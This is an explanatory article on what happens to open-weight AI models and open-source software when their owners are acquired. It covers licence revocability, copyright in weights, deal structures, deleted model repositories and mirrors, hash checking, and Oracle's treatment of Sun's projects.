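# Do open-weight model releases survive an acquisition? Precedents from open-source software companies

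## What does a buyer take over when it acquires an open-source or open-weight company?

Open-source software is software that anyone may use, change and pass on for any purpose. Companies write much of it and earn money from support, hosting or paid extras. Larger firms have been buying those companies for decades. Oracle's purchase of Sun Microsystems, which owned the Java programming language, is one of the best-known cases. Many AI developers now do something similar by releasing open-weight models. They publish a model's trained parameters, which anyone can download and run, but often not the training data or code. These developers have become takeover targets too, so people who depend on their models have reason to ask what a new owner could do.

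### What a licence gives away

An open-source licence is a standing grant of rights to anyone who receives the work. The Apache License 2.0, which dates from 2004, is common for both software and models. Under the standard text, as it appears in SPDX's *Apache License 2.0* (SPDX is a public catalogue of licences), each contributor gives every recipient a copyright licence that is "perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, no-charge, royalty-free, irrevocable". Recipients may copy the work, build on it and distribute the result. They need only pass on a copy of the licence, mark changed files and keep the existing notices. Each contributor also grants a patent licence, which ends for anyone who sues claiming that the work infringes a patent.

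The license gives recipients no right to the owner's trademarks, so anyone else who continues the work after a sale needs a new name for it. It also provides the work "as is" and does not oblige any owner, including a buyer, to fix it, publish another version or keep the files online.

Some licences let people read the code but forbid certain uses, usually competing ones. These are source-available licences, and they are not open source. Elastic, the company behind the search engine Elasticsearch, moved from Apache to terms of this sort in February 2021. Its main complaint, as Foster (2024), in *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, recounts, was that Amazon profited from the program without collaborating in return. The move was a case of relicensing, which means publishing later versions of a work under different terms from the earlier ones. The earlier versions stayed under Apache, and Amazon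 used them to start OpenSearch. That is a fork: a separate continuation of a project, started from its published code by people outside the owner's control. (Nobody had bought Elastic. An owner does not need a takeover to change its mind.)

### Why weights are not source code

Programmers write and edit source code, and anyone who has it can change any part and rebuild the program. Weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training produces. With only the weights, a user can run the model, train it further on new examples (fine-tuning) or shrink it to fit a smaller machine, but can't repeat the original training or check what went into it.

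This makes it hard to say what "open source" would mean for a model. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the usual definition for software, expects a program to come with source code in the form a programmer would prefer for modifying it. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* explains that when the OSI turned to AI, it found that nobody had a clear answer to what that form was. The definition it settled on in 2024 covers the parameters and code that gives "the full specification of how the data was processed and filtered" (quoted in Mitchell (2024), *OSI AI*). It also requires enough information about the data for someone else to build a substantially equivalent system, but not the data itself. Schneier (2024), in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, calls this terrible. Schneier argues that the training data is the source code, because data is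 how a neural network gets programmed, and that a definition that permits secret data makes no sense.

Few developers meet even the OSI's definition of open-source AI. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe the definition requires.

In a takeover, the missing training recipe matters more than the dispute over the term "open source". If a software firm's new owner stops publishing, outsiders still have the code they need to write the next version, though they may lack the programmers. Outsiders also keep the finished model if an AI lab's new owner stops publishing, but the owner holds the means of making its successor.

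Many developers also write their own licences for their weights instead of using a standard one, and set limits that an open-source licence would not allow. Trust Atlas' *Open weights* gives Meta's Llama models as the typical case. Anyone can download them, but the licence restricts commercial use above a certain number of users. What a buyer can do with such a licence depends on the powers it reserves for the licensor, which could be broad. *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses* (2024) proposes AI licences that would let the licensor force users to update to the newest version, accept new restrictions or stop using the model. The paper concedes that this would depart from tradition, since open-source grants have historically been treated as irrevocable. A buyer of a lab that had used such terms would acquire the power to restrict or end the use of models already released,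 a power that the Apache licence does not give.

### What changes hands and what does not

The buyer of a whole company gets its trademarks and copyrights, including whatever copyright exists in the weights. It also gets the company's accounts on hosting platforms, where people download code or weights. GitHub is the main platform for code, and Hugging Face, which has more than 3 million models by Nvidia's count, is the main one for models. Whoever controls an account decides what visitors find at the address they already know.

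The buyer also gets everything the seller never made public, including unfinished and unreleased models, the training data (as far as the seller had the right to hold it), and the pipeline, which is the software that turns data into a trained model. It also gets the staff, for as long as they choose to stay. The pipeline and the people who know it can command a high price even when the resulting models are free. In August 2026 the chip maker Nvidia agreed to pay $6 billion to license the pipeline of Poolside, a lab that had released its own model openly, and to offer jobs to 109 Poolside employees, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia pays Poolside $6bn to license its model factory*. Nvidia has not explained why the licence is worth that much.

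The buyer does not acquire the copies on other people's machines and, under a licence like Apache, has no power over the rights that came with them. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter with a long list of corporate signatories, states, "Once released, the weights are beyond the original developer's control". The letter presents this as a risk because bad actors keep their copies too, but it limits a new owner just as much. Some of those copies are mirrors, which are published files kept by someone other than the original publisher, often for others to download.

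### Who has to agree to new terms

Copyright in code first belongs to the person who wrote it or to that person's employer. A project that accepts work from outsiders ends up with many copyright holders unless it arranges otherwise. The usual arrangement is a contributor agreement, a contract that gives the project's owner broad rights in contributors' work, often including the right to relicense it. *Good modelling software practices* (2024) distinguishes two forms. Contributors can transfer the copyright itself, as scientists used to do with journals, or keep it and give the project permission to exercise it.

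*Real-World Recommender Systems for Academia* (2017) describes an open-source project that had no contributor agreement. When its owners wanted to switch to another open-source licence, they had to contact everyone who had ever contributed, and the change took several months. The developers of Mr. DLib, a recommendation service for academic libraries, had worked on that project, so they had each new Mr. DLib developer sign an agreement that lets the operator modify the contribution, sell it or change its licence. *Licensing the Mizar Mathematical Library* (2011) describes a different solution to the same worry about "copyright fragmentation". The people behind the library, a collection of computer-checked proofs, pooled the rights in an association, which may sell commercial licences but must spend the proceeds on its own goals. A buyer that acquires a company gets the rights pooled in that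 company, but not rights pooled in a separate association.

How much a contributor agreement matters depends on the licence. Copyleft licences, such as the GNU General Public License, require anyone who distributes a changed version to use the same licence again. If two hundred people hold copyright in a copyleft program, its owner cannot move the next version to closed terms without getting their consent or replacing their work. If they have all signed agreements that allow the change, the owner can make it alone, and so can a buyer of the owner. The looser Apache licence lets anyone who changes the work put "additional or different license terms" on the result. The owner of an Apache project can therefore restrict later versions without an agreement, provided it keeps the notices and leaves the old versions under the Apache licence.

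This issue seldom comes up in the same form with AI models, because a lab usually trains its weights with its own staff and on its own machines, so there are no outside contributors whose permission is needed. However, a lab that started from somebody else's model has to respect that model's licence.

### Three forms of deal

When a buyer purchases the company itself, it acquires the company's shares. The company continues as a subsidiary and keeps its copyrights, accounts and contracts in its own name, but the new parent decides whether the subsidiary publishes anything further.

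In an asset purchase, the buyer lists the assets it wants, such as the copyrights and the training pipeline, and the seller keeps the rest. Who can publish the next version then depends on what is on the list. One side could end up with the pipeline and the other with the name and the download page.

In a licence-and-hire deal, the buyer licenses a company's technology and hires its staff without buying the company. *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger* (Fridman, 2026) treats Microsoft's 2024 deal with the chatbot maker Inflection as the model for the others. Nearly all of Inflection's roughly 70 employees left for Microsoft, which paid the remaining company $620 million for a licence and another $30 million for an agreement not to sue. Inflection continued under new leadership and began selling its technology to businesses. Nvidia's deal with the chip designer Groq was similar. Nvidia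 took a non-exclusive licence and hired Groq's founder and president, while Groq continued under a new chief executive. PYMNTS's *Nvidia Pays $6 Billion to License Poolside AI Model-Development Software* quotes an Nvidia spokesperson as saying, "We haven't acquired Groq".

The smaller company in such a deal keeps the right to publish its next model, because a non-exclusive licence leaves its own rights intact. But it may no longer have the staff to build that model. Poolside's three founders are staying, but shortly before Nvidia made its 109 job offers, the chief executive, Eiso Kant, had put the whole engineering and research team at under 115 people. The buyer can use what it licensed to make its own models, within the terms of the licence, and has no duty to publish them.

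The form of a deal also affects whether antitrust authorities can review it beforehand. In the United States, companies must notify these authorities of large acquisitions of "assets or stock". Microsoft and Inflection filed no notice. Fridman argues that deals like theirs should count as acquisitions of assets because they transfer know-how and business information. The law firm Mintz (2026) reports that the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two US antitrust authorities, has also raised the question of whether such deals count, but has not settled it.

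### Three questions, and an invented lab

People who ask whether open releases "survive" an acquisition may have any of three things in mind:

1. Do the published versions stay usable?
2. Do new versions appear?
3. Does the place from which people download stay open?

The answers can differ widely, as a hypothetical lab called Marram shows. It has twenty-five employees and one published model, Marram-1, which it released under Apache 2.0 on its Hugging Face account. A hospital runs a copy of the model on its own server, and a university keeps a mirror. Marram-2 is half trained when a large cloud company buys the whole lab.

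The hospital can keep using Marram-1, fine-tune it on its own records, and give a copy to another hospital, all without the new owner's permission. But the model may become less useful each year if nobody fixes its faults or adapts it to new hardware.

The buyer now sets the lab's release policy, which is what an owner publishes, when, and under which terms. It could release Marram-2 under Apache, put it under a custom licence, sell access to it over the internet or drop it. The choice will depend largely on what else the buyer sells. A cloud company might give Marram-2 away because free models increase demand for computing power. If the buyer also sells a model of its own, Marram-2 would compete with it. Outsiders can fork Marram-1 by training it further and publishing the result under a new name, but they would not have Marram's data or pipeline.

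The buyer can leave the download page up, put a sign-up form in front of it or delete it. If the buyer deletes it, the Apache licence still allows the university to offer its mirror to the public, but newcomers would have to find that mirror and trust that nobody had tampered with the files. Hugging Face is a separate company that can also be acquired, which is a risk unrelated to Marram's buyer.

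If the cloud company had bought only the pipeline, the data and the half-trained Marram-2, Marram would still run the download page but have nothing new to put on it. If the cloud company had instead taken a licence and hired twenty of the twenty-five employees, Marram would still own everything, but only five people would be left to finish Marram-2. Marram-1 stays usable in every scenario.

### Why the matter is pressing in late 2026

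Buyers have recently made deals for several parts of this chain. Semafor's *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for nearly $13 billion* (2026) reports that Nvidia agreed to that purchase in September, a month after it made a deal with Poolside and the payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter for $7.5 billion. OpenRouter passes users' requests to many different models, and eight of the ten that handled the most text there in August had open weights, according to Mozilla. The US Justice Department is now asking whether owning Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026).

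## Can a new owner withdraw weights that are already public?

To withdraw a published model completely, a new owner would have to end the rights of everyone who holds a copy and then remove every copy. The licence determines whether the owner can end those rights. The Apache licence doesn't allow this, while the free licence for the FLUX image models allows it at any time. Removing every copy of a popular model is hopeless, but an obscure model may well disappear along with its download page.

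### The two common open-source licences

Apache's copyright grant can't be revoked. Under the text SPDX publishes, it lasts even for a user who loses the patent licence by suing. Apache also lets recipients sublicense the work, so they can grant others the rights they received. Someone who finds the model on a mirror after a takeover therefore doesn't need the new owner's permission.

It is unclear from the license text whether a takeover extends the patent grant to the buyer's own patents. Each contributor licenses the relevant patent claims it can license, and the definition of a corporate contributor includes any company that controls it, so buying the lab might license some of the buyer's patents. But the buyer might argue that the grant covered only patents the lab held when it published the weights.

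The MIT licence lets anyone who obtains a copy of the licensed work use, change, distribute, sublicense and sell it, provided that the copyright and permission notices stay attached. It has no termination clause, but it doesn't describe the permission as "perpetual" or "irrevocable" either. A buyer could therefore argue that it can withdraw the permission, because American law sometimes lets an owner withdraw a permission that it gave for nothing. Users could answer that they built products in reliance on the permission, and that courts can stop an owner from withdrawing it in such a case. They could add that the owner did get something in return, since they had to keep the notices. The users' position looks much stronger, but it rests on these arguments and not on an express promise in the licence.

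### Custom model licences

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) grants a "limited license" that isn't described as perpetual or irrevocable. The agreement stays in force until it is terminated, and Meta can terminate it only if the user is in breach. The licence also ends automatically if the user sues, claiming that Llama or its outputs infringe the user's rights. After termination, the user must stop using the model and delete it.

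Users can breach the Llama 4 licence in many ways. Anyone who distributes the model or a product containing it must display the words "Built with Llama", and a model improved with Llama must have a name that begins with "Llama". A buyer of Llama could terminate the licence of a company that forgot the label, even if Meta had never objected to such breaches, and would not need to change the licence to do so.

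Users must also follow an acceptable-use policy, a list of forbidden uses that the licence incorporates by linking to a web address. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) directs readers to the same address for the "most recent copy". A new owner that controlled the address could add a prohibition and argue that it applied to everyone. Existing users would reply that they had agreed to the policy as it stood, and that no clause gives Meta a general power to amend the agreement. The licence doesn't settle the question. Meta does edit licences after posting them. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) logs a change to the Llama 3 licence on August 13, 2026. That change only updated some web addresses, but it's a good reason for users to keep a dated copy of the terms they accepted.

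Under the Llama 4 licence, companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model was released need separate permission from Meta. A new owner can't lower that threshold later to include smaller companies.

The FLUX terms are much less secure for users. Black Forest Labs publishes the weights of some of its image models for non-commercial use. Its *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1* describes the grant as "revocable", and the company may terminate it without cause "at any time upon notice". Users must then stop using and distributing the model and any versions they have fine-tuned. They may keep using the images they made, because the clause on outputs survives termination.

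A buyer of Black Forest Labs would acquire this power, but would have difficulty giving notice to people it can't identify. Visitors to the developer's Hugging Face page must accept conditions before they download the weights, but the licence lets others, such as the model republisher Unsloth, re-host them for non-commercial purposes. Unsloth's *FLUX.2 [dev]* offers the unmodified weights under the same licence without requiring visitors to accept conditions first. Paying customers would be easier to reach, because Black Forest Labs' *Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* require them to report how much they use the model. The terms also require them to delete the weights and anything derived from them when the licence ends.

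Nvidia, by contrast, has made its licence harder to revoke. Under its Open Model License Agreement of October 2025, Nvidia (2025) granted perpetual rights that were "revocable" on stated grounds. Users lost their rights if they sued over the model for copyright or patent infringement, or if they disabled a safety guardrail without replacing it with a similar one. Nvidia could also update the agreement to comply with laws and regulations, and users then had to accept the new text or stop using the model. This was a narrower form of the forced updates proposed in *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses*. The licence that Nvidia (2026) released in April dropped the guardrail and update clauses. Its grant is irrevocable and ends only for users who sue over the work for patent or copyright infringement. A model published under the October terms presumably stays under them unless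 Nvidia releases it again.

### Why the licences survive a sale

After a share purchase, the lab still holds the copyright and is still bound by the licences it granted.

In an asset purchase the copyright does change hands, but a seller can't sell more than it has. If a lab has already given the public permission to copy its model, the buyer gets a copyright with that permission attached. Under the US Copyright Act, a non-exclusive licence in a signed writing prevails over a transfer of the copyright if the licensee took the licence before the transfer. Lawyers could dispute whether a text file in a download folder counts as signed, but the general principle leads to the same result.

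### What *Jacobsen v. Katzer* settled

The leading American case on open licences concerns software for controlling model trains. Robert Jacobsen managed a group that wrote the software and gave it away under the Artistic License, an early open-source licence. Matthew Katzer copied some of the files into a commercial product. According to *Breach of Conditions in Free and Open Source Software Licenses* (Berquist, 2008), he did not describe his changes or include the licensing information, although the licence required both.

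The trial court refused to order Katzer to stop. It reasoned that the licence was "intentionally broad", so ignoring its terms might be a breach of contract but was not copyright infringement. The distinction matters because courts are much readier to halt copying when they find infringement. The usual remedy for breach of contract is damages, and the harm from a missing credit in free software is hard to value in money.

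The appeals court disagreed in August 2008. According to Creative Commons' *Jacobsen v Katzer*, it held that the terms were conditions of the permission, not merely contractual promises. Someone who copies without meeting the conditions has no permission and can be liable for infringement. Crowell & Moring's *In Rare Copyright Decision, Federal Circuit Affirms Enforceability of Open Source License* (2008) explains that the court sent the case back because the trial court had made no findings on Jacobsen's chances of winning. The appeals court did not decide that Katzer had infringed.

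Under the ruling, a model's new owner can enforce the conditions of its open licence through copyright law, so users should fix any missing or incorrect notices. But the court also accepted that an owner who demands credit and disclosure instead of money is getting something of value. This helps users by weakening the argument that an MIT licence is a favour the owner can withdraw. Nobody in the case was trying to revoke a licence, so the court had no reason to rule on whether an owner can do so.

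### Does copyright cover weights at all?

All of this assumes that copyright protects weights, which is uncertain. Copyright covers original expression, and in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a case about a computer-generated picture, a US appeals court confirmed that the author must be human. People write the training code and choose the data, but an optimisation program sets the value of each weight. A developer could argue that its choice of data and methods shaped the weights, much as an editor's choices shape an anthology, which copyright does protect.

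Companies have drafted their licences differently to deal with uncertainty over what rights exist in model weights. Meta licenses its "intellectual property or other rights" in Llama 4, which covers whatever rights it turns out to have. Nvidia's April 2026 licence includes "learnt weights" in its definition of a work of authorship.

If copyright covers the weights, the owner can act against anyone who copies them without permission, including people who never agreed to a license. It can also send Hugging Face a takedown notice. If copyright doesn't cover them, the owner has to rely mainly on contract, which binds only those who accepted it. Under Meta's terms, any use of Llama counts as acceptance, but someone who got the file from a mirror and never saw the terms could fairly argue that they never accepted them. Copyright would still cover the accompanying code and documentation. Europe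 also has a separate database right, which may or may not cover weights.

Whether copyright protects model weights makes little difference to users of an Apache or MIT model, who either have a licence or don't need one. It matters most where the licence is revocable. If copyright applies, a buyer of Black Forest Labs could end all non-commercial use and sue anyone who carried on, whereas without copyright it could pursue only the people who had accepted the terms. It would be unwise to rely on weights being unprotected until a court has confirmed it.

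### What happened when publishers deleted their files

None of these licences obliges the owner to keep a model online. One small developer's licence, listed in ScanCode LicenseDB as *aixfunestudio model 1.6*, explicitly allows the developer to remove its models at any time without notice and makes users responsible for downloading them immediately.

Taking a model down stops many casual users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but a determined person can still get it if somebody has stored it or uploaded it elsewhere.

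Microsoft could not fully withdraw WizardLM-2, a family of language models that its researchers released in April 2024 and deleted the same day because they had missed a required test for toxic output. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*, several people had already downloaded the model and soon uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. Microsoft had announced an Apache licence for the smallest and largest models in the family, which allowed others to re-host those two. OctoAI, a company that ran open models for customers, had just put the largest one online when Microsoft withdrew it. According to OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*, the company kept offering the model as "experimental" and tested its toxicity itself.

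Removing Stable Diffusion 1.5 caused more trouble because so much other software depended on it. Runway, which had published this image generator in 2022, deleted the repository from Hugging Face in August 2024. A surviving copy of one of its discussion threads, *Delete v1-5-pruned.ckpt* (elit333, 2023), shows that the repository had about 10,700 likes. Runway's reason is unclear. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) raised the possibility that the removal was connected with people using the model to make sexual images of children.

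Programs that looked for files at Runway's address stopped working. The developer Dhruv Nair told users of Diffusers, a software library for running image models, that their code should still run if their computers had kept a copy of the repository. Otherwise they had to point it to a different repository. One user, aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, assumed the error came from not having accepted the licence and asked for a reset. Another user replied that the repository was gone and linked to one with the same content.

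There were several such copies, including one that ZXC172 calls an "archival re-upload" in *Stable Diffusion v1.5*. The model's licence, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, allowed people to share copies. Its copyright grant is irrevocable and includes the right to distribute the model, as long as the licence's restrictions on certain harmful uses go with it. The licence also asks users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version, and a new owner might cite that clause to encourage people to move to a replacement.

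However, a mirror is lawful only if the original release was. Stability AI had funded the model, and someone had earlier asked Hugging Face to take down Runway's repository. In the thread *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face flagged the repository as having potentially disputed rights and asked both companies to explain their positions publicly. If Runway had lacked the right to publish the model, its licence would not have protected anyone who copied it. A buyer that finds such a defect in a lab's old releases might be able to challenge mirrors that the licence would otherwise protect.

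Stability AI's own pages for Stable Diffusion 2 and 2.1 later went offline too. One person noticed while trying to reproduce a published paper, and another while halfway through a project. Other users pointed them to unofficial copies and advised them to download the files, about 101 gigabytes, while they still could.

In July 2026 Microsoft released Mage-Flow, a small image model, with its code under the MIT licence (KOCPC, 2026). Microsoft's model page is no longer on Hugging Face, but an individual with no connection to Microsoft had archived the weights and re-uploaded them. The model card for that mirror, *Mage-Flow*, describes the files as unmodified and cites the MIT licence as permission. Comfy-Org's *Mage-Flow* holds another set, repackaged for ComfyUI, a program for running image models.

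Users can also keep models available after a platform removes them, whether or not there was a good reason for the removal. In 2025 the model-sharing site Civitai banned models designed to recreate the likeness of real people, after pressure from payment processors. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users had organised to save the models and moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

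A company that re-hosts a model may add its own terms. On its *GLM-5.3 Flash* page, Nvidia offers an MIT-licensed model from the Chinese lab Z.ai. Nvidia's own agreement governs the download, and the MIT licence appears below it as additional information. Anyone who wants only the MIT terms can look for the weights elsewhere.

### How often models disappear

Few people have tried to count how often public model repositories disappear. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) reports that 95 of 52,227 repositories, or about 0.2%, became inaccessible during the study. Their owners may have deleted them or just renamed them. The figure isn't an annual rate, and it counts all repositories equally, whether they were unused or as widely used as Stable Diffusion 1.5.

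That second limitation matters because the famous cases make models seem more likely to survive than they are. People saved WizardLM-2 because they were excited about it, but most models don't attract that kind of attention. *Learning From the Best* (2026) started from a February 2026 crawl of nearly 2.7 million repositories on Hugging Face. Of the 967,002 left after removing recent and very small ones, only 66,909 had at least two likes. Likes are a crude measure, but if hardly anyone has liked a model, probably no one is keeping a spare copy. Downloads are also concentrated in a few models. About half of the models have fewer than 200 downloads in total, while the top 0.01% account for 49.6% of all downloads, according to Hugging Face figures quoted in TechnologyChecker's *Open-Source AI Adoption 2026*.

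A buyer that deleted a small lab's specialised models, such as ones for reading old handwriting, could well remove them from public view. People who had already downloaded the models would keep their rights, but others might not know whom to ask for a copy.

Users of closed models, which run only on the developer's servers, are still worse off because outsiders have no copy to put back online if the developer shuts a model down. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, examined 74,029 papers on language technology. Of the 20,575 that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 34.3% relied on at least one that had since been shut down. In 1,348 papers, every closed model used from these companies had been shut down.

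### How to check that a copy is the original

Anyone can upload a file and call it Stable Diffusion 1.5, but users can check whether it matches the original by comparing the two files' hashes. A hash is a short string computed from the whole file, 64 characters long with the common SHA-256 method. Changing a single number in the weights produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make an altered file with the same hash.

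Suppose Marram's buyer has deleted the page for Marram-1, and a clinic wants to use the university's mirror. The clinic needs the original file's hash from somewhere other than the mirror. Hugging Face displays the SHA-256 hash of each large file on that file's page, so an archived copy of the page may have it. The hospital that downloaded Marram-1 before the sale can also compute the hash from its own copy. The clinic then downloads the mirror's file, runs a command such as `sha256sum` on it and compares the two hashes. If they match, the files are identical. Large models come in several parts, and the clinic has to check each of them, as well as the smaller files that hold settings and code.

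A hash mismatch doesn't prove that anyone has tampered with the model. Converting weights to another format or shrinking them to save memory also changes the hash, so repackaged files like Comfy-Org's may not match the originals. If no record of the original hash survives, the best substitute is to compare mirrors from people who downloaded the model independently. File type also matters because older formats such as .ckpt can contain code that runs when a user opens the file, while the newer safetensors format holds only data.

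### What each licence leaves to a new owner

Under every licence below, a new owner can delete its own download page and choose different terms for later versions. The last column lists what else it can change.

| Licence | Can the owner revoke the grant? | May others re-host the weights? | What else can a new owner change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | No. Users who bring a patent suit over the work lose only their patent licences. | Yes, with the licence and notices | Nothing |
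| MIT | The text is silent. An attempt would probably fail. | Yes, with the notices | Nothing, unless a court accepts revocation |
| CreativeML OpenRAIL-M | No, as long as the user respects the restrictions | Yes, with the same restrictions | It can issue a new version and ask users to switch. |
| Meta's Llama 4 licence | Only for breach. It also ends if the user sues over rights in Llama. | Yes, with the licence, notice and "Built with Llama" label | How strictly it enforces the terms, and the posted use policy, though a change may not bind existing users |
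| Black Forest Labs' non-commercial FLUX licence | Yes, at any time, on notice | Yes, non-commercially, until the owner terminates | Whether anyone may go on using the model |
| Nvidia's October 2025 licence | Only on stated grounds, such as disabling a guardrail | Yes, with the licence and notice | The terms themselves, if laws or regulations require it |
| Nvidia's April 2026 licence | No. It ends only if the user brings a patent or copyright suit over the work. | Yes, with the licence and notices | Nothing |

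## What happened to Sun's open-source projects under Oracle?

Oracle completed its purchase of Sun Microsystems in January 2010. Oracle earned most of its income from proprietary software, especially its database. Sun's largest business was selling servers, but it also gave away a good deal of software, including the Solaris operating system, the MySQL database, the OpenOffice suite, the Java language and a programmers' tool called Hudson. Oracle acquired these projects together but treated them very differently, so its general attitude to open source can't by itself explain what happened to them.

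Sun had a commercial reason to give software away, because free software increased demand for its servers and support contracts. In *Fork Yeah!*, Cantrill describes Solaris as a loss-leader that Sun paid for with revenue from hardware and support. Cantrill was an engineer at Sun, later worked for a company that relied on a Solaris fork, and has little good to say about Oracle. After the acquisition, Oracle owned the hardware business too and could have continued Sun's approach.

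### OpenSolaris: Oracle stopped publishing the source

Sun opened most of Solaris in 2005 as OpenSolaris, under a licence it wrote for the purpose, the Common Development and Distribution License (CDDL). The CDDL applies copyleft file by file. Anyone who distributes a changed file must publish that file's source, but may combine it with closed files. Sun needed this flexibility because contracts with other firms prevented it from opening everything. The closed portion was small, but it included several drivers, parts of the encryption code and a piece of the C library that no working system could do without (D'Amore, 2010, *Illumos*). Outside contributors had to assign their copyright to Sun.

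Oracle skipped the OpenSolaris release planned for March 2010 and gave the project's governing board no explanation, according to Computerworld. In July the board threatened to dissolve itself unless Oracle appointed someone to talk to it. On August 13, Oracle's plans came out in a leaked memo to Solaris engineers, which Cuddletech's *OpenSolaris R.I.P* (2010) quotes at length. Oracle would keep the CDDL license on existing files, but it would publish source code after each full release of the commercial product instead of every night. It did not want competitors to gain an advantage from its innovations "before we do". The board resigned ten days later, in a motion that Webmink (2010) reproduces.

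Oracle did not keep even the reduced promise. It released Solaris 11 in November 2011 and, as Cantrill points out, published no source with it. The CDDL did not prevent this, because the copyright assignments meant Oracle owned the outsiders' contributions as well as Sun's own code.

A replacement, illumos, already existed. D'Amore, an engineer at the storage company Nexenta, had presented it on August 3, ten days before the memo. He and a few others had rewritten the closed parts or replaced them with code adapted from BSD, another open relative of Unix. They meant illumos to be a fully open version that would keep taking updates from Oracle, but it became a fork when the updates stopped.

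Simon Phipps, a member of the governing board and formerly Sun's chief open-source officer, had said in July that he doubted anyone outside Oracle could keep the system going, since most of the engineers who knew it worked there. Cantrill similarly says that the community under Sun had "the right to fork, but not the power". By his account, the whole team behind the diagnostic tool DTrace then left Oracle within 90 days, as did all the primary inventors of the ZFS file system. Nearly all of the engineers who left joined companies building on illumos.

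The illumos developers also stopped requiring contributors to assign their copyright, so contributors keep the rights to their own work. Oracle can't put illumos improvements into closed Solaris without publishing those files under the CDDL.

Oracle cut Solaris development heavily even after closing the source. In September 2017 the company cut about 2,500 jobs, according to unofficial tallies in Fortune (2017). Cantrill estimated, from talking to people on the team, that core Solaris engineering had lost around 90% of its staff. The illumos developers continued to publish their code.

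### OpenOffice: the developers left before Oracle had decided anything

Sun bought the German company StarDivision in 1999 and released the source code of the company's office software as OpenOffice the following year. Sun kept selling StarOffice, a version with extra features. OpenOffice's main licence was the LGPL, a milder copyleft licence that lets closed programs use the open code as a component.

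In September 2010, members of OpenOffice's Community Council set up a nonprofit, the Document Foundation, and forked the program as LibreOffice. Oracle had not announced any plan to close OpenOffice, but the members had just seen what happened to OpenSolaris. According to Birkinbine's *Conflict in the Commons*, they intended the fork as a precaution until Oracle made its intentions clear. Oracle called their membership of both bodies a conflict of interest and asked them to leave the council, which ended most outside work on OpenOffice. By spring 2011, Oracle had given up on the product and was laying off most of its OpenOffice developers. In June it gave the code and the name to the Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after many open-source projects.

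Oracle gave the OpenOffice.org code and name to Apache rather than to The Document Foundation, which had most of the active developers and would have liked the name. Because Apache publishes under its own licence, Oracle relicensed the code from the LGPL, using rights that contributors had given Sun. After that, LibreOffice could use anything Apache published, but Apache could not use LibreOffice's copyleft code.

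Most of the developers worked on LibreOffice, although OpenOffice was far better known. In October 2020 the Document Foundation published an open letter asking Apache to tell its visitors about LibreOffice, because OpenOffice had not had a major release since 2014. Many people were still downloading OpenOffice from the address they knew, though no sale or licence change kept them there.

### Hudson: a quarrel over a name

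Hudson automatically builds and tests a program whenever a programmer changes it. Kohsuke Kawaguchi wrote it at Sun and released it under the MIT licence, then left Oracle a few months after it bought Sun. A dispute over hosting began in late 2010, when Oracle was moving java.net, the site that hosted Hudson's code, to new infrastructure. The move locked developers out for a time, and they decided to transfer the code to GitHub. Oracle objected and said it owned the name "Hudson".

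After negotiations failed, Hudson's contributors voted 214 to 14 in January 2011 to rename the project Jenkins. Oracle maintained that Jenkins was a fork and that Hudson would continue, but within months it was arranging to transfer Hudson to the Eclipse Foundation, a nonprofit that eventually retired it. Jenkins became the standard tool of its kind.

Oracle never closed any of Hudson's code, and the MIT licence let the departing developers copy all of it, so Oracle could withhold only the name. Doing so had little effect because Hudson's users were programmers, who heard about the change almost at once. OpenOffice, by contrast, had users from the general public, many of whom never heard of LibreOffice.

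### MySQL: open code, closed extras

MySQL looked the most at risk of everything Sun owned. It was a free database widely used by websites, and Oracle was the largest seller of paid databases, with 44.3% of the market in 2008, according to a figure Birkinbine cites. European regulators delayed the entire Sun purchase because of MySQL, and approved it after Oracle made public five-year pledges about the database.

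MySQL's original company published the database under the GPL and sold separate licences to firms that wanted to build it into closed products. That business works only if one company holds the rights to all the code. Sun bought those rights in 2008 for about $1 billion, and Oracle acquired them when it bought Sun.

Michael Widenius, who co-founded MySQL, campaigned against the sale to Oracle. Supporters of the deal pointed out that anyone could fork the code. LWN's *The ongoing MySQL campaign* quotes his reply that a right to fork is little protection when the buyer can target the core developers, since a project withers without them. He had already started his own fork, MariaDB, and had taken some of those developers with him.

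Oracle kept the MySQL server open source but began selling closed-source extensions. According to openlife.cc's *State of the MySQL forks* (2011), on September 15, 2011 it announced a thread pool, which helps a busy server handle many connections, and two plugins for logging in with Linux or Windows accounts. Widenius objected in Monty Says' *Oracle adding close source extensions to MySQL* (2011) that outsiders had done part of the work. eBay had contributed an earlier thread pool, and Widenius's company had written the interface that the login plugins used. A commenter replied that Oracle's thread pool was not eBay's code, and Widenius corrected some details but stood by his complaint.

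According to the same post, some of MySQL's own managers had wanted closed-source extras for years before Oracle took over. A shareholder agreement stopped them until Sun bought the company. They then announced a closed-source backup tool, but Sun's management overruled them. Oracle later let the plan go ahead.

A fork can't copy this business because Oracle owns the MySQL code and can combine it with closed parts, while MariaDB's developers have to follow the GPL's copyleft terms. VillageSQL, a newer fork, is bound by the same terms, and Levin (2026) says in *How VillageSQL does open source* that it adopted MySQL's licence for that reason.

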